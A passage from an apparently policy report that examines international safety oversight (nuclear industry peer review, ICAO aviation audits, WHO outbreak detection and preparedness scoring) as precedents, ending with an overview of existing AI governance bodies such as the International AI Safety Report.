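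The NRC can partly check INPO on the public's behalf. It receives some of INPO's data, and its staff may observe evaluations if the company agrees. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules without the company reporting it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. These arrangements protect the public better than complete secrecy would, provided the regulator is independent and uses what it learns.

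### A regulator in the background

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill admired INPO and recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. But it wanted the institute to supplement government oversight, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* notes. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had already insisted on strong federal regulation as well, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

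The NRC, in turn, relies on INPO for some of its work. It accepts training programmes that a board within INPO's system has accredited, and checks each year that the accreditation process still meets federal rules. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections, and in March 2026 the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme, Nuclear News (2026) reported. The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the agency. Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026) describes how President Trump fired one of its commissioners and required a White House review of all its draft rules.

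Relying more on INPO is risky while new companies are entering the industry. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member. Companies without plants of their own have less reason to fear a competitor's accident than the utilities had in 1979, and many have never seen the benefits of an INPO review. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

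## Auditing aviation regulators: the International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, publishes a percentage score for almost every national aviation regulator, whereas WANO keeps its reviews of nuclear plants confidential. Ho and colleagues list ICAO among the precedents for an international body that would set AI standards. ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, but other governments can refuse to let them land.

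### Trusting a foreign inspector

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944. The convention obliges members to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by an aircraft's home country if that country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

When a Kenyan airliner lands in Rome, Italian officials may check its papers and walk around the aircraft, but they do not take the engines apart or test the pilots' flying. For that, they rely on inspectors in Kenya. Italy therefore needs to know whether Kenya's rules match the international ones and whether the Kenyan inspectors have the training, time and authority to enforce them.

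### How a standard is made

ICAO's standards fill 19 annexes to the Convention, on subjects from pilot licences to runway lighting. A panel of experts, nominated by governments and international organisations, usually writes the first draft. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 specialists, reviews the draft and sends it to all member states, which normally have three months to comment. The Commission then revises the text and passes it to the Council, the 36 states that the members elect every three years. The Council can adopt the standard by a two-thirds vote, but a majority of all member states can still reject it.

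This usually takes at least two years, and members then need time to prepare. In 2025 ICAO circulated a proposal to make the management of air traffic flows a compulsory service. According to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*, the target date for applying it is November 2030.

A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of a "difference" between its own practice and the standard. When the Council amends a standard, members have 60 days to give this notice. ICAO tells the other states, so they know that certificates from that country may guarantee less than usual. If an aircraft or a pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate or licence must include a note of this, and the aircraft or pilot needs permission to enter each foreign country. States cannot opt out of the rules for flying over the high seas, where no country has sovereignty.

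ICAO's standards are therefore less binding than their treaty basis suggests. But the duty to declare differences is useful, and the Basel Committee's members do not have it in this form. Its weakness is that it relies on governments to report their own shortcomings, which many have done late or not at all. In the records, a country that files nothing looks the same as one that complies with every standard.

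### From voluntary reviews to compulsory audits

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), became the first to assess for itself whether the home countries of foreign airlines were supervising them properly.

ICAO started its own reviews in the mid-1990s. They were confidential and, like the IAEA's missions, voluntary. Meanwhile accidents were increasing, and ICAO expected growing traffic to make this worse. In 1997 the heads of the world's aviation authorities called for compulsory audits, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in 1999.

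The first audits covered crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and airports in 2005. Governments at first saw only summaries of each other's results, but in 2006 they agreed to make the main findings public within two years. In about a decade, aviation moved from the system that nuclear regulators still have to one that is compulsory and largely public. One reason is probably that governments already accepted each other's certificates every day and wanted to know how far they could trust them.

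### What the score measures

The auditors look for eight "critical elements" that every country needs in order to supervise aviation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for 159 countries:

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
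| 3. Authorities with staff, money and clear duties | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Checks before granting a licence or certificate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Continued inspection afterwards | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving the problems found | 55.1% | 57.1% |

To produce these scores, auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", of which the 2020 edition has 790. Each question concerns one critical element in one field, such as airworthiness. If the country cannot show enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The overall score is called effective implementation:

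**effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, for example because it does not design or build aircraft. If its answers to 490 of the remaining 700 are satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent. Correcting 35 of its 210 failures would raise the score to 75 per cent.

Every question counts equally, so the country could gain those five points by revising its manuals and still have too few inspectors. ICAO therefore also calculates one score from "priority" questions, which cover matters that significantly affect flight safety, and another from the last three elements, which concern what regulators do in practice.

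Progress has been slowest in that last group. Average scores for the first five elements rose by 9.6 percentage points in ten years, but those for the last three rose by only 3.7. The gap between technical compliance and effectiveness is widest in western and central Africa, where countries averaged 83 per cent for their aviation laws and 36 per cent for resolving safety problems. Resolving these problems requires inspectors who can ground an airline and expect their minister to support them.

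Small countries can share inspectors. One authority in the eastern Caribbean supervises aviation for Grenada, Saint Lucia and several of their neighbours. ICAO offers to assess such regional bodies for a fee, so that governments know how far to rely on them.

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average score had reached 69 per cent in 2025. The average was 78 per cent in the region covering Europe, Central Asia and North Africa, according to a presentation by ICAO (2026). It was 66.6 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026), and 62.2 per cent in Africa, according to *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation by the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC). A country's score can differ widely from its regional average, and Côte d'Ivoire's latest is almost 94 per cent.

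Anyone can look up a country's results in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare them with another country's. The IAEA asks readers of its nuclear reviews not to make such comparisons. Publication benefits good regulators as well as embarrassing weak ones. When Fiji scored 76.25 per cent, its aviation authority pointed out that this was above the regional and world averages.

### Old scores and postponed audits

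In 2013 ICAO replaced its fixed cycle of audits with "continuous monitoring". Countries report their progress online, and ICAO chooses which countries to visit based on earlier results, the amount of air traffic and how quickly each country is fixing its problems. It can also demand specific information or send a smaller team to check whether a country has corrected earlier failures.

Nigeria scored about 70 per cent in a full audit in 2023. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that a validation team arrived in April 2026 to examine evidence of its corrective work, and that its preliminary new score was 91.4 per cent. The prospect of a higher score gives states a strong incentive to act on findings. But these visits are meant to recheck earlier failures, so they are less likely to reveal that something satisfactory in 2023 has since got worse.

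Full audits are rare. ICAO carried out 15 in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to audit every member. Some published scores are so old that Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, sees a need to explore a time limit for audit results, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Auditors recorded 2,862 new findings in 2025 and closed 985, according to the same newsletter.

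ICAO compared 89 audits from the ten years to 2024 with the same country's previous result and found that 50 scores had risen and 39 had fallen, with an average gain of about five points. It takes this as a sign that audits improve oversight. In more recent figures from a paper by ICAO (2025), covering 2022 to 2024, 25 countries gained an average of 11 points and 17 countries lost an average of 17 points, so the total gains and losses almost cancelled out. Some of the losses may come from changes in the questions, but an old score is not a safe guide to a regulator's present condition.

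Governments sometimes ask to postpone an audit, often too late for ICAO to visit another country instead. They postponed seven activities in 2025, when ICAO carried out 20. ICAO's manual now lets it respond by demanding information and, if that fails, by declaring a "significant safety concern". This is its most serious finding, and normally means that a regulator is letting somebody operate without meeting minimum requirements, which creates an immediate safety risk. Allowing this finding after a postponement is sensible, because a country with something to hide could otherwise do better by avoiding the auditors than by admitting them.

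Nine such concerns were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Africa had 15 in 2012 and three in 2025. These concerns are warnings about the regulator, and ICAO cautions that they do not necessarily indicate a fault in any particular airline.

### Other governments supply the penalty

ICAO's audits are most effective when the governments of large markets act on similar information. Microsoft notes that the United States and the European Union run their own assessments based on ICAO standards and may restrict flights from countries that do badly.

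The FAA puts countries in Category 1 if their regulators meet ICAO standards and Category 2 if they do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer scrutiny but cannot add new ones. American airlines also have to stop selling seats under their own flight numbers on those airlines' planes. These restrictions apply to all of the country's airlines, however well run, because the FAA is judging the regulator.

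The European Union can be more selective. Since 2006 it has published a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. It can list a single company or every airline that a country has certified, and it can later remove airlines one at a time. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, but readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and a few others in 2009. The last Indonesian airlines came off the list in 2018. Removing airlines individually rewards those that improve faster than their regulator, but each removal also leaves the regulator with one fewer powerful company demanding reform.

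As with the FATF's grey list, countries are pressed to comply by the threat of losing access to a market, but here a government decides on the exclusion instead of each bank. A government's decision is more predictable, but it can be suspected of favouring the country's own airlines. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States, while their American competitors could keep expanding in the same market. The FAA had found real failures to meet ICAO standards, and Mexico amended its aviation law before regaining Category 1 in September 2023. Still, ICAO would be a more credible judge because it has no airlines of its own to favour. This is a good argument for having it audit every country, including the United States, which it audited in 2024.

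### Thailand's two recoveries

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that officials had been certifying airlines without checking them properly. The country's fleet had grown quickly with the boom in cheap flights, and its aviation department had only a handful of qualified inspectors.

By the end of March, before the formal result, Japan and South Korea had blocked new flights by Thai airlines, which had already sold tickets for some of them. ICAO gave the Thai government time to correct the problem, judged its response inadequate and published a significant safety concern in June, marked with a red flag on its website. In December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. The European Union examined the case that month and decided against a ban.

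The Thai government replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority in October 2015 and hired advisers from the British regulator's consulting arm. It then made every airline with international flights reapply for its certificate under a much more thorough procedure. Airlines that had not finished by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. ICAO removed the red flag the following month, a little over two years after publishing it.

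The American downgrade lasted until April 2025. Exclusion from the US market did the country little harm, because Thai Airways had just closed its Los Angeles route and no Thai airline was flying to the United States when the FAA announced the downgrade. The red flag threatened flights within Asia, on which Thai airlines and the tourist industry depended. The two episodes involved the same regulator and much the same standards. They suggest that a penalty works faster when it threatens existing business, although the FAA also made its own assessment and may have been harder to satisfy.

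### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Flying has become much safer since the audits began. The number of fatal accidents has fallen, whereas ICAO projects that it would have risen as traffic grew if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest rate seen between 1975 and 1999.

This does not show how much the audits contributed. Over the same period, aircraft improved, warning systems stopped many crews from flying into mountains, and airlines trained their pilots better. ICAO credits a combination of causes. A convincing test would have to compare later accidents in countries that raised their scores with those in similar countries that did not, and the projection does not compare countries.

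Such a test would also be hard because fatal accidents are so rare. Large airliners on scheduled flights had ten in 2024 and four in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. One accident can change a country's record for years, and most countries with weak regulators have none in a given year. Counting all accidents gives more data. Africa's latest rate is 3.39 accidents per million departures, according to AFCAC, compared with 2.2 worldwide in 2025. This fits the idea that weak oversight leads to deaths, but African airlines also have poorer airports and less navigation equipment.

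There is better evidence that the audits improved regulators than that they reduced deaths. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority because of an audit finding, and Nigeria corrected failures that auditors had listed. Better regulators plausibly lead to fewer deaths, but nobody has measured this effect well.

### When the leading regulator was wrong

Regulators rely on each other to approve aircraft designs as well as to certify individual aircraft. Each new type of airliner needs a design approval, called a type certificate. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the examination. Other regulators then usually validate the certificate after checking selected features, since repeating the whole examination would take years. For Boeing's aircraft, the rest of the world relied on the FAA.

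The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

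The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, a legal and long-established practice. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later found that the documents Boeing submitted did not present the software as one complete function, so FAA staff had little chance of judging its full effect, and regulators abroad had even less. The mistake spread through mutual recognition to every country that accepted the aircraft.

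For decades other regulators had followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft, but several grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China acted the day after the second crash, and Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed within another day. At that point the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so on 13 March.

Foreign regulators did not go back to simply trusting the FAA after the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA ordered new pilot training. The European regulator reviewed the design itself and approved it in January 2021. Canada approved the aircraft the same month but added a procedure for pilots to silence a distracting false alarm. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. The European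 regulator also announced that it would examine more of the safety-critical parts of future American designs itself.

Political quarrels can prolong separate reviews, as many people suspected in China's case. But the MAX case is a strong reason to keep enough expertise in several countries to question the leading regulator. Europe could review the design because it already had engineers who certified Airbus aircraft. Most countries have no such engineers and will keep depending on a few foreign regulators, whether or not they trust them.

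ICAO's audits cannot replace that expertise. An auditor can check that a country has qualified engineers and a procedure for approving designs, but does not examine a particular aircraft's software. The IAEA's 2007 mission to Japan had the same limitation.

### Russia and the limits of exclusion

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back hundreds of aircraft from Russian airlines. Most were on the registers of Bermuda and Ireland, whose authorities could no longer be sure that anyone was maintaining the planes properly. Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates in March. Russia kept the aircraft, put them on its own register and issued new certificates, although the Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once.

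Mutual recognition depends on knowing which authority is responsible for an aircraft, and nobody outside Russia could say which was responsible for these. ICAO declared a significant safety concern that June. By then the FAA had moved Russia to Category 2 and the EU had put 21 Russian airlines on its list. In October Russia won too few votes to keep its seat on ICAO's Council, and in 2025 it failed to win the seat back. That year the Council also ruled that Russia had broken the Convention when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. It was the first time the Council had decided such a dispute between members on its merits.

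None of this changed Russia's position on the aircraft, and the safety concern was still open at the end of 2024. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian airlines within days of the invasion, for reasons unrelated to safety, so a downgrade could remove almost no further access. The airlines still had a very large domestic market and flights to countries that had not joined the sanctions. Thailand had reformed within about two years to protect its access to foreign airports, but Russia had already lost the access that mattered most, and better supervision of its airlines would not have restored it.

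## Detecting outbreaks and reviewing preparedness: the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, runs a system for spotting outbreaks early and organises reviews in which outside experts score countries on their readiness for epidemics. The experts had recently scored about a hundred countries when COVID-19 spread to almost every country within a few months in 2020, so the scores can be compared with how those countries fared. Nobody can say how well ICAO's audit scores predict fatal air crashes, because such crashes are so rare.

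### What governments must report

The International Health Regulations legally bind almost every country. Earlier versions covered only a few named diseases, so they did not apply to SARS, a new and deadly lung infection that spread from southern China in 2003. The outbreak led governments to finish a revision they had been negotiating for years. The 2005 Regulations, which took effect in 2007, cover any event that could become an international emergency, even if its cause is unknown.

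Local health workers who see more illness or death than expected must report it up the chain. National authorities should assess an urgent report within 48 hours by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

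If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Those 24 hours start only once the government reaches a conclusion, so a government that takes longer to decide can notify the WHO later without missing the deadline.

Timely reporting depends on a state's willingness as well as its capacity, as *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out. A country that reports early gives other countries time to prepare, but they may respond by closing their borders to its people and goods. Under the Regulations, states should avoid unwarranted restrictions, but 174 countries, territories and areas had restricted travel by 23 March 2020, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars disagree about whether this broke the Regulations.

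### Watching the news for outbreaks

The 2005 Regulations let the WHO use unofficial sources, so it does not have to wait for governments to report outbreaks. Its main tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system whose software collects articles in many languages from news sites, official web pages and specialist services, sorts them by disease and place, and groups those about the same event. Many of the results are irrelevant, such as stories about an old outbreak or an "epidemic" of crime, so analysts read through them, pick out the few worth pursuing and look for other evidence.

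If an event still seems worrying, the WHO asks the government concerned to verify it. The government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows. The IAEA has no similar way to examine a nuclear regulator that has not invited it.

The WHO's highest alert is a "public health emergency of international concern". Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declares one after consulting a committee of outside experts. The affected country can present its case to the committee, but the director-general makes the final decision. He can then recommend measures to governments, which are free to ignore them.

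### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) is the report of an inquiry set up at the request of the WHO's members. The panel pieced together the first weeks from published studies, interviews and internal WHO documents:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a pneumonia patient's sample to a private laboratory |
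| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus |
| 3 January | The WHO formally asks China for verification, and China describes 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A complete genome becomes public |
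| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people, and a WHO team reaches Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee is split on whether to recommend an emergency |
| 30 January | Tedros declares an emergency |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

The news reached the WHO by three routes on 31 December. EIOS picked up a post on ProMED, an American-based service that shares outbreak reports. The post was a machine translation of a Chinese business site's report on one of the notices, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says it appeared at 11:59 p.m. on 30 December in North America. Taiwan's disease control agency also saw media reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. The WHO's own office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission.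 Dawn reported that the WHO later corrected its chronology to make clear that this office, not the Chinese government, had alerted it.

The scanning therefore worked. The WHO learned of the outbreak within about a day of the notices to hospitals, and its information was much more specific than the IMF's warnings before 2008. But the WHO was lucky that a journalist saw the notice, because the commission had demanded secrecy, according to a chronology from Oxford University Press (2024). The head of China's disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media.

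The public bulletin described 27 cases of viral pneumonia but did not mention that a laboratory had detected a new coronavirus. Software that reads the news can detect that people are falling ill, but not what laboratories have found and left unpublished. The Wuhan institute had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome nine days before a genome became public. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* also describes gaps in what China told the WHO, and attempts by Chinese authorities to discipline people who spoke publicly about the epidemic.

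### Where the time went

By the end of December there were signs that people were infecting each other with the virus. For example, a woman had visited the seafood market that investigators suspected, and her husband and son had similar chest scans although they had not been there. The WHO cautiously told countries that spread between people was possible. The Independent Panel thought the WHO could have advised them to assume it was happening until evidence showed otherwise, as a precaution with any new respiratory infection.

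The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared one. In the summary of its report (2021), it called the alert system "too slow — and too meek".

By far the longest delay came after the alarm. On 30 January there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and the emergency committee believed that strong measures could still interrupt the spread. Only a minority of governments took comprehensive action. Many waited until March, when the WHO used the word "pandemic", a term that does not appear in the 2005 Regulations. By then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and concluded that governments had not understood the threat and had preferred waiting to acting on uncertain evidence.

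Because the epidemic was doubling every few days, the days lost in January did more harm than the same delay would have done later. But an earlier declaration would have achieved little if governments had ignored it too. Governments that did respond early had often been through an earlier epidemic, particularly SARS.

More precaution would also mean more false alarms. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared, and governments may stop listening to an organisation that always assumes the worst. This is a good reason to declare formal emergencies only in serious cases, but a weaker reason to hold back advice about how a new virus might spread, because countries can act on such advice fairly cheaply by protecting health workers and preparing tests.

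### Scoring a country's defences

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review of a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes its two stages. The country's own experts first assess it, and then a team of outside specialists, some from other countries, visits to make its own evaluation. The WHO publishes the reports on its website.

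In the version that countries used before the pandemic, the reviewers scored 49 indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories and emergency planning, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*. Each indicator gets a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Limited |
| 3 | Developed |
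| 4 | Demonstrated |
| 5 | Sustainable |

More than half of the WHO's members had completed a JEE by the end of 2021. JEE scores are much easier to compare than the findings of an IAEA mission, though the WHO meant them to help countries track their own progress, not to rank them. Researchers compared countries anyway, because the pandemic offered a way to test the scores. Lee and colleagues note that the United States had scored 82 per cent and Bangladesh 46 per cent, yet the United States recorded about four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people.

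### Did the scores predict the pandemic?

One such pair of countries proves little, since Americans are older on average and more of them had illnesses that made the virus dangerous. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test across many countries, using the JEE and the Global Health Security Index, an unofficial ranking of 195 countries that had put the United States first. Neither score was a good predictor of how soon countries found their first case or how many deaths per million they had recorded by 1 July 2020. Countries with more air passengers from China found cases sooner, whatever their scores, and countries with older populations had more deaths.

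In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They used modelled estimates of infections and deaths because official counts missed many of them. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and adjusted the share of infected people who died for factors such as age. They then tested 28 possible explanations for the differences that remained. Neither preparedness score was associated with fewer infections or a lower risk of death after infection.

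Trust was associated with fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world might have had 40 per cent fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do. For trust in government, the figure was 13 per cent. Both estimates assume that trust itself reduced infections, which is uncertain because countries with low trust between people also tend to have more corruption and inequality.

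*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compared COVID-19 with ordinary infectious diseases in 91 countries. Countries with higher JEE scores had fewer deaths from ordinary infections in 2019, even after adjustment for age, wealth and access to health care, but they did not have fewer recorded deaths from COVID-19. Three months into the pandemic they had recorded more COVID-19 deaths, though this link was no longer significant after six months or a year.

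The contrast makes sense because health services already have tests and often vaccines for familiar diseases, whereas a new virus requires them to expand testing very quickly and politicians to make unpopular decisions. Jain and colleagues point out that the JEE focuses much more on whether plans and systems exist than on how well they work. Like the FATF, it has difficulty getting from technical compliance to effectiveness.

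### Better-prepared countries count more deaths

Defenders of the scores have a strong reply to the early studies. A country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses them. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, measured this effect:

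**share of deaths recorded = reported deaths ÷ estimated deaths**

By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75 per cent of their Covid-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent, which distorts comparisons based on reported deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used estimated deaths instead and adjusted for age and income. After these changes, a 10 per cent higher JEE score was associated with a death rate about 15 per cent lower in the first 300 days.

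Undercounting therefore explains much of why well-prepared countries seemed to do worse. It is still unclear whether preparation helped, because Bollyky and colleagues used estimates from the same American institute and found no link. They adjusted for more background factors and, because they were testing 28 explanations at once, set a much stricter standard for statistical significance, which the 15 per cent figure would not have met. One of Ledesma's co-authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the Global Health Security Index.

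The choice of dates also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in large EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores on the index went with more deaths early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

A newer study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of deciding who died of COVID-19. It counts, in 59 countries, all deaths above the number expected from earlier years. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths. But the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone, so a high score may mainly reflect that a country is rich and well governed. The study needed complete monthly death records, so it provides little evidence about the poorest countries.

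Preparedness scores seem to be a reasonable guide to how a country copes with familiar diseases but a poor guide to how it will cope with a new pandemic. Although the JEE was not designed to rank countries, that is only a partial defence of its scores. If a higher score does not mean that a country is safer in a pandemic, it is also a doubtful measure of that country's own progress. The Independent Panel recommended regular drills, with any weaknesses fixed immediately. Drills would at least show whether officials can carry out their plans.

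### New rules and an unfinished treaty

Governments amended the Regulations in 2024. India, New Zealand and the United States had proposed that countries assess an event within 48 hours of their national contact point learning of it, and Malaysia and Russia had suggested something similar (WHO, 2023). This would have made it harder to delay a notification by prolonging the assessment. But the article on notification in the amended text, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, has no such deadline, and the 24 hours still run from the assessment.

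The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which should prevent the confusion over words that occurred in February 2020. They also created a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries and a committee to help states carry out the rules. WHO (2024) notified governments of the changes on 19 September 2024, and they took effect for most countries a year later. The United States had asked for the tighter deadline under President Biden, but it rejected all the amendments under President Trump.

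Tedros had meanwhile proposed that governments review each other's preparedness, much as they review human rights records at the UN. In the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, a country's leaders and ministries prepare a national report to discuss with other governments. The idea is to involve presidents and finance ministers, who can provide money that health officials cannot. The Central African Republic hosted the first pilot in 2021. The review is voluntary, and a few pilots cannot show whether it changes budgets.

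The most ambitious reform is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about pathogen sharing. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. This exchange addresses a problem that arose in 2007, when Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford.

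Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to complete it. In September, negotiators were still debating which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part and how to set up an advisory group (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegations saw no reason to rush. France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS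 Annex*).

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that the bargain would work. A company can often get the same virus from another country, and it may be impossible to prove whose genetic data it used. Love would leave the data open and require companies to share their products as a condition of government approval to sell them. This would be easier to enforce, and scientists could keep collaborating freely. However, it would rely on the governments of large markets to impose the condition, and poorer countries have little reason to trust them after waiting so long for COVID-19 vaccines.

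### The United States leaves

President Trump gave notice on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and what he saw as unfairly high American payments. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, providing about a sixth of its income in 2022–23, and it left with about $260 million in membership fees unpaid.

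The remaining members agreed to raise their mandatory fees by 20 per cent, but this did not fill the gap. They cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and the WHO announced that it would lose almost a quarter of its staff. Most of its money had come from voluntary contributions, and donors can stop these much faster than members can agree to replace them.

The effect on information is harder to measure. In January 2025 the US government told staff at its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop working with the WHO. The agency's laboratory in Atlanta had long been one of a small group that analysed flu viruses from around the world for the WHO. EIOS can still pick up news of a US outbreak as easily as one elsewhere, but it cannot collect virus samples or unpublished laboratory results, the kind of information that was missing on 31 December 2019. The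 WHO now depends on the US government's goodwill for those, because the country has left the organization.

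## What exists for AI and what has been proposed

Governments have two regular scientific reports on AI, some technical standards and a network of testing institutes. For review, they have little more than a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies. When the WHO asks a government about a suspected outbreak, the government must send a first reply within 24 hours, but no international body has a similar right to ask about an AI model that has behaved dangerously.

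### Scanning: two reports modelled on the climate panel

Both scientific reports borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, who volunteer their time to assess published studies. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then review a short summary with the authors present and have to agree on every sentence.

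This last step makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later. It also lets delegates tone down sentences they dislike, although the authors can refuse wording that the evidence does not support. The whole process is slow. The IPCC published its fifth assessment of the physical science of climate change in 2013 and its sixth in 2021.

Experts write the *International AI Safety Report*, and governments do not approve it line by line. Governments asked for the report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about 100 experts. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who can criticise the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide on the text. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report describes what general-purpose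 models can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

This is much faster than the IPCC, but governments can more easily ignore a text they have not approved. According to Time magazine, the United States declined to back the second edition.

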